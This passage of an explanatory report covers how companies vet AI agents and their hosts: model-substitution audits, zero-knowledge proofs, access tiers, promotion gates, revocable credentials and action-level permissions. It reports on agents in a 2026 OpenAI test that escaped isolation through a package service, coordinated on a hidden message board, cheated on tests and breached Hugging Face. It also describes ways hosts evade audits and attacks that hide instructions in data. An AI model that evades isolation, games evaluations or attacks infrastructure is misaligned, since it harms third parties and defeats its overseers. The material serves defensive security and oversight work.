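Compression was harder to detect. SUMMARK flagged 8-bit versions of the three larger models at least 91% of the time, but for the smallest model the rate fell as low as 4%. Rewriting the summaries reduced average detection of substituted models to 79%. A host could also train a substitute to imitate the marked summaries, and in the worst case the auditor accepted 63% of the imitations.

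SUMMARK works only if the host runs the adapter, so it suits a vendor that has agreed to an audit. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that it checks only the summary. A dishonest host could have the genuine model write the summary and another model write the code.

Another problem for the coding agent is that SUMMARK might not detect a backdoored copy of the vetted model, because it identifies a model by its family and size, which the copy shares. The adapter would probably work on that copy too, and its summaries could pass.

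### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A host can prove mathematically that it used particular weights to produce a reply, without trusted hardware and without revealing the weights. The host first publishes a cryptographic commitment to one set of weights. For each reply, it generates a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produce that reply from the customer's input. The company could check the commitment against its vetted copy.

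The proof also has to cover the random numbers used to pick each word of a reply. Otherwise a host could generate many replies with the right model and send the one it preferred.

Such a proof would survive TEE.fail, because it doesn't depend on a secret inside a chip. The obstacle is the extra computation needed to produce it, which Cai and colleagues describe as substantial for large models. Jin and colleagues call such proofs prohibitive compared with protected hardware. As a rough indication of scale, Liang and colleagues needed 131 seconds to prove a test score for a model with 13 billion parameters.

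An agent may call its model dozens of times in one task. If each call took 131 seconds to prove, a bug fix with 50 calls would need almost two hours, and a model as large as Composer 2 would take far longer. The vendor could instead commit to all its replies and then prove a few that the company picks at random. This would catch a vendor that routinely uses a cheaper model, but would probably miss a single altered reply among thousands.

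The company also needs these proofs less than most customers do, because it holds the weights and can recompute a sample of replies with roughly the compute needed to run the model. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful when a vendor refuses to share its weights. But then the company couldn't have scanned the weights either, and a proof would show only that the vendor keeps using the same unexamined model.

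## Deciding which privileges to grant and when to check again

The company now has results for all five of the vendor's claims, but some are much stronger evidence than others. A matching file hash almost certainly means the files are identical, while a clean backdoor scan only makes a backdoor less likely, and nobody had a good estimate of that likelihood before the scan. To decide which privileges to grant, the company has to consider how much damage the agent could do with the requested access.

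### Four levels of access

Most requests fit one of four levels: reading public data, reading internal data, making changes that somebody reviews, and acting unsupervised on critical systems. The table below suggests what evidence to require at each level, depending on who holds the weights. Each row's requirements add to those in the rows above it. The table is an original illustration, not a standard, and nobody has tested it in practice.

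| Access | The organization holds the weights | A vendor hosts the model | Another organization's agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public data | Files that match their signed hashes, in a format that runs no code | A named operator | Nothing beyond the limits on any visitor |
| Read internal data | A declared base model, and a weight comparison that confirms it | The same declaration, a black-box ancestry test, and a contractual duty to report model changes | A contract with the operator and a credential tied to a private key, for that customer's own records only |
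| Write with review | A neuron-by-neuron comparison with the base model, clean scans of two different kinds, and a verified record of the fine-tuning | The same evidence from a delivered copy of the weights or an independent auditor, plus attestation of the running model | A signed request for each change, which a person or a fixed rule checks |
| Act unsupervised on critical systems | Verified training records for the base model too, and a long history of reviewed work | The same, with weights and harness on attested hardware that the vendor doesn't own | Not available |

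The second level assumes that there are limits on where the agent can send data. An agent that can read internal files and reach any website can leak those files, even if its access is labeled read-only, so the company should block all outgoing connections that the job doesn't need.

The last column is less strict than it looks. For example, a supplier can use a fixed rule to check the price, credit limit and delivery address when a customer's purchasing agent places an order. If the rule catches every order that would hurt the supplier, the supplier has little reason to care which weights produced the order.

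Few agents would reach the bottom row today, because it requires training records from the base model's developer. A company may accept the risk anyway, but a named manager should sign for it.

A rough calculation shows why the evidence should increase with the access:

`expected loss = chance of a backdoor × chance that nobody catches the harm × damage`

Suppose one malicious change to the company's products would cost $20 million. A clean result from the half-blind scan left about a 1 in 1,800 chance of a backdoor. If a backdoor were certain to act, the expected loss from an unsupervised agent would be about $11,000. Reviewers who catch 70% of bad changes would reduce it to about $3,300. Trusted training records, which lowered the chance of a backdoor to about 1 in 18,000, would cut the expected loss by about $10,000 for the unsupervised agent but only $3,000 for the reviewed one. These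 figures help compare options, but they depend on a guessed starting rate. A company that couldn't survive a $20 million loss should also be more cautious than these averages alone would justify.

### Gates that enforce the policy

A team in a hurry can ignore a written policy, so a program should enforce it. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate" that every model must pass before it enters a training, fine-tuning or production environment. The gate works as follows:

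1. It checks the file format and refuses formats that can run code during loading.
2. It verifies signatures and build records, if the model has any.
3. It scans the files and software packages for malicious code.
4. For a high-risk model, it can also use reports from a test run, such as unexpected network connections.
5. It allows, quarantines or blocks the model, and records the reasons.

In one example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in an unsafe format. The gate quarantines it and lists possible fixes, such as repackaging the files or supplying a signature. If a test run then shows suspicious connections, the gate blocks the model.

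Quarantine is useful because missing evidence is different from bad evidence, and many honest publishers don't sign their models. But somebody has to deal with the quarantined models, or teams will start asking for exceptions.

Tan and colleagues give no test results yet, but they plan to try the gate on a compromised software package, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with planted backdoors. They would count the attack steps at which at least one rule triggers, time the gate, and measure false alarms on clean files. The first measure can overstate the protection, since a rule can trigger at one step without stopping the attack. They acknowledge that static checks cannot fully detect backdoors, so the company should feed its own scan results into the gate.

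#### Credentials that stop working after a change

A promotion gate checks a model on arrival, but the agent can change afterwards. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, addresses this by tying an agent's certificate to its model and tools. The certificate names the model's provider and version and contains a hash of the tool list, which covers each tool's version, code and permissions. At every request, the verifier computes the hash again:

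`allow only if hash of current tools = hash in certificate`

The verifier also checks who issued the certificate, whether anyone has revoked it, and whether the agent's level is high enough for the credential it requests. If the agent gets a web browser, the hashes no longer match, and the agent loses access until a person or organization authorizes the new set of tools. New conversations and memories don't affect the hash, so ordinary work continues.

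Zhou tested the design on five cooperating agents running on Claude models. The checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to a task of about 60 seconds, or less than 0.02%. They caught all seven staged attacks, including a swapped model and an altered tool, and raised no false alarms in 90 normal runs.

The human work is a bigger burden than the computing. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools that change weekly needs about 520 certificate operations a year. At 15 minutes each, these would take a person 130 hours. Zhou suggests approving ranges of tool versions in advance, which saves time but would let a malicious minor update through.

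A more important gap for vetting is that the certificate identifies the model by name and version instead of by its weights. In the test with a swapped model, the certificate named Claude Sonnet 4 while the agent was running Claude Haiku 4.5. A backdoored checkpoint under the approved name would pass.

Zhou's fallback is to repeat some recorded requests on the declared model and compare the answers. This detected backdoored versions of three small models at least 90% of the time in every configuration. But it works only if the model gives nearly the same answer each time. On a scale where 1 means identical text, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 on average, and those from Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169. The best threshold for telling models apart was 0.146, so a genuine Kimi model would often be mistaken for a different model. The company can avoid this problem by using attested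 hardware to tie the certificate to the vetted weights. For closed tools, the hash covers only the published description, so a provider could still change the underlying code unnoticed.

#### What the checks stop

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) measured how much each check contributes. They simulated eight organizations whose agents exchange requests, and staged 14 kinds of attack using five small or older models. The table shows how often attacks failed before and after they added a check of the agent's model, tools and standing instructions.

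| Attack | Stopped without the check | Stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model | 0% | 100% |
| Someone replaces a tool | 81% | 100% |
| Someone rewrites the standing instructions | 27% | 100% |
| Someone hides instructions in data the agent reads | 52% | 52% |

Even without the check, some attacks failed because the model refused to cooperate. This never happened after a model swap, because the substitute continued the work.

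In a simulation, turning on every check, including those on certificates and each database action, raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%. Normal tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks took roughly 174 microseconds per request. But the simulation ran as a single program in which nobody could falsify the reports. In the version that Nguyen and Husain released for real use, the agent's host reports which model is running, and a dishonest host can lie, though attested hardware would make this harder.

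### Ending access completely

The company should set separate time limits for its approval of the agent, which might last 90 days, and for each access token, which might last a few minutes. To end the agent's access, the company stops issuing tokens. The last one soon expires, even if some service isn't notified of the decision.

However, work the agent has already started can outlast its token. Suppose the coding agent has queued a software build, scheduled a nightly job and passed some of its permissions to a sub-agent. The build server may check the agent's authority when it accepts the build but not again before running it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a three-part shutdown. First, the authorization server stops granting anything under the old approval. Each service then puts up a "fence", a rule to refuse any action that depends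 on that approval. Finally, a coordinator accounts for messages still travelling between services.

In a small software test, a scheduled action still took effect when the researchers only cancelled the task or only stopped new grants. The services rejected the action once they had fences. If a service can't confirm that it has closed every path, the result is "indeterminate", and the company should assume the agent can still act there.

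Old approvals can also remain in the agent's software. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examines how eight production agents store their users' decisions. In one example, the software keeps only the first word of an approved command, so a user who allows one use of `chmod`, which changes who may open a file, creates a stored rule for `chmod`. Such a rule could carry over to a new model that nobody has vetted, so the company should delete stored approvals whenever it checks the agent again.

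### What should prompt a new check

A fixed interval is a useful fallback, but most new checks should follow a change. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, list a changed prompt or model, a removed tool and a leaked credential among the reasons to revoke access. They also want fresh approval for new tools. For the coding agent, the rules could look like this:

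| Event | How the company finds out | What to repeat | Access in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weights, adapter or compression | The attestation report contains a different hash | Hashes, ancestry comparison and scans | Old version only |
| New tool or harness | The tool list or software has a different hash | Code review, and tests of the model in the new harness | Old version only |
| New host | The report comes from an unlisted processor | Checks of the hardware and its location | None from the new host |
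| New owner of the vendor | Contractual notice or the company register | Ownership, liability and control of the signing keys | Reviewed changes at most |
| Better scanner or newly published attack | Security news | A scan of the stored copy | Unchanged unless the scan flags the model |
| Leaked key or unexplained action | Logs and alerts | A full investigation | None |

A change in the vendor's ownership is the easiest change to miss, because every hash and key stays the same. The new owner decides what goes into the next update, though the sale doesn't make the vetted weights more dangerous.

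The "old version only" entries work only if the contract requires the vendor to keep the old version running. Otherwise, an urgent update would force the company to choose between an unvetted model and no agent. A vendor that wants to ship a new model every week should agree to a slower schedule for this customer or pay for weekly checks.

### Deciding the coding agent's case

The vendor wants write access to the company's source code. Suppose the checks produced these results:

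| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Operator | Confirmed, and the contract makes the vendor liable |
| Declaration | Complete, except that the base model's teachers are unknown |
| Signatures | Every file matches |
| Ancestry | Strong match with Example-Base 3.0 and no other model |
| Training record | Missing: the vendor kept ordinary logs but no signed record of its fine-tuning |
| Scans | Trigger reconstruction found nothing, but the detector for edited neurons flagged the model |
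| Running model | The attestation report matches, on hardware that an independent cloud provider owns |

The gate should quarantine this model. Until somebody explains the flag, the agent can work on public code in an isolated test environment that contains nothing sensitive.

The reviewer investigates the flag first. At the assumed rate of backdoors, only about 1 in 107 of this detector's flags would be correct, which is too few to justify accusing the vendor. The reviewer downloads Example-Base 3.0 from its developer and compares the two models neuron by neuron. Fine-tuning has changed most neurons slightly, and no neuron stands out.

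Nobody has measured the error rates of this comparison. If it misses one edited model in ten and never flags a clean one, the chance of an edit falls from about 1 in 107 to about 1 in 1,060, roughly what it was before either scan. The company can now let the agent read the billing code and suggest fixes as text, which an engineer copies in by hand.

The agent still can't be given write access because the record is missing. The vendor can't create a trustworthy one afterwards, so it repeats the run on protected hardware, starting from a verified copy of Example-Base 3.0. The company inspects a sample of the bug fixes beforehand and supplies the starting value for the random numbers.

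The new run produces a slightly different checkpoint, so the earlier scans no longer apply and the reviewer has to repeat them. This time every scan comes back clean. The company grants write access with review, on these terms:

- The agent can propose changes on a separate branch, and two engineers must approve each one.
- It can't change the tests, the build scripts or anyone's permissions.
- It can connect only to the code server and its own model.
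- The approval lasts 90 days, or until one of the listed events.

The company doesn't let the agent work unsupervised because Example-Base's developer has published no verifiable training records, and the scans could have missed a backdoor already in the base model.

If the vendor had refused to repeat the run, the agent would have kept suggesting fixes as text. If the comparison had shown seven neurons with enormous changes, the company would have removed all access and sent the evidence to the vendor, which might have been the victim.

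### An attack by agents of known origin

An agent could pass all of these checks and still behave badly, because a model's lineage does not determine its conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its own models. It had no doubts about the agents' origins, because it had trained the models, held their weights and ran the servers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

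The agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access exposed on the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They then used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before OpenAI came forward, said the company did not know which model was behind the attack. The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials and tightened its admission controls. Vetting agents would not have protected Hugging Face, because these agents never applied for access.

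Vetting the model's lineage would not have warned OpenAI either. OpenAI's account suggests that the problem came from habits such as cheating on tests, which training may have reinforced, so a search for planted backdoors would have missed it.

However, a fuller training history might have helped. When OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model, it found that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code. In late May, an internal team had also seen an agent use the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. A customer should therefore ask what a model did during training and what data it learned from. Even an honest vendor may not know, since OpenAI found some of the pattern only with monitors it had improved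 after the attack.

In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production ChatGPT harness and standing instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. An approval should therefore specify the weights and harness it covers, and lapse when either changes.

Lineage records also help after an incident. OpenAI quarantined the main model's weights, but if other companies had already built agents on a model like that, only those with accurate records would know which agents to switch off.

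A well-behaved model can also go wrong because of something it reads. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, checking the agent's model and instructions gave no protection against commands hidden in data. Two models never resisted these attacks, and another resisted them 93% of the time. Knowing which model an agent uses is therefore informative if somebody has tested that model's resistance.

### Whether to limit permissions instead

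Some researchers conclude that organizations should concentrate on what an agent may do. Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding on each action separately instead of trusting an agent broadly in advance. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, compares this to medicine, where a doctor needs a valid licence and a check for drug interactions to prescribe certain drugs, but nobody monitors the doctor's reasoning. For an agent that wants to release new software, the procedure would be:

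1. The agent states what it wants to do, and a control program gives the request a random identifier.
2. The agent collects signed statements from the testing system, the code-review system and a security scanner. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The control program verifies the signatures and applies a fixed rule. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the tests must pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two people must have approved it, no review comments may remain open, and the scanner must have found no serious flaws.
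4. If the request meets the rule, the program releases the software itself or issues a token for that one action.

The agent can't forge the statements because it doesn't have the signing keys. This protects the company equally whether a backdoor, a hidden instruction or a mistake caused the request. Vetting can't provide that protection. The company should add this procedure to its own release process.

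The procedure has limits too. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that an agent could split a harmful goal into steps that are each permissible. Collecting several statements for every action would also be too slow for routine work. A subtle flaw that escapes the tests, reviewers and scanner would still satisfy the rule.

Permissions are least effective when the job needs broad access. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "hijacked authorized agent" on shared scientific supercomputers, which obeys an attacker's hidden instructions while using a legitimate user's credentials. The agent passes both identity and permission checks. Confining it doesn't help much, because it needs files, tools and a network connection to do its work. In the paper's comparison, a strict sandbox detected only two of four attacks.

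The July incident followed a similar pattern. OpenAI had cut its agents off from the internet and from one another, but the agents needed a way to install software packages, and they escaped through the package service.

Li and colleagues propose narrower limits based on the agent's current task. Their system, AEGIS, watches which files, programs and network addresses an agent uses, and once a second compares them with a list for that task. For the worst violations, it can stop the job and revoke the agent's credentials. It detected all four attacks, usually within about half a second, but by then 50 to 519 bytes had typically left the machine, which is enough for a password. The researchers staged the attacks themselves, and AEGIS cannot detect a violation that its list leaves out.

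A company that can afford only one kind of protection should generally start with permissions, because they limit harm from more causes than vetting does. For an agent that files expenses, spending limits and human approval of large claims may be enough, and an expensive search for backdoors would add little. But the coding agent's job is to change source code, and no permission setting can separate a good fix from one with a subtle flaw. The company has to rely on its reviewers to notice the flaw, and on vetting to reduce the chance that someone has trained the agent to write one.
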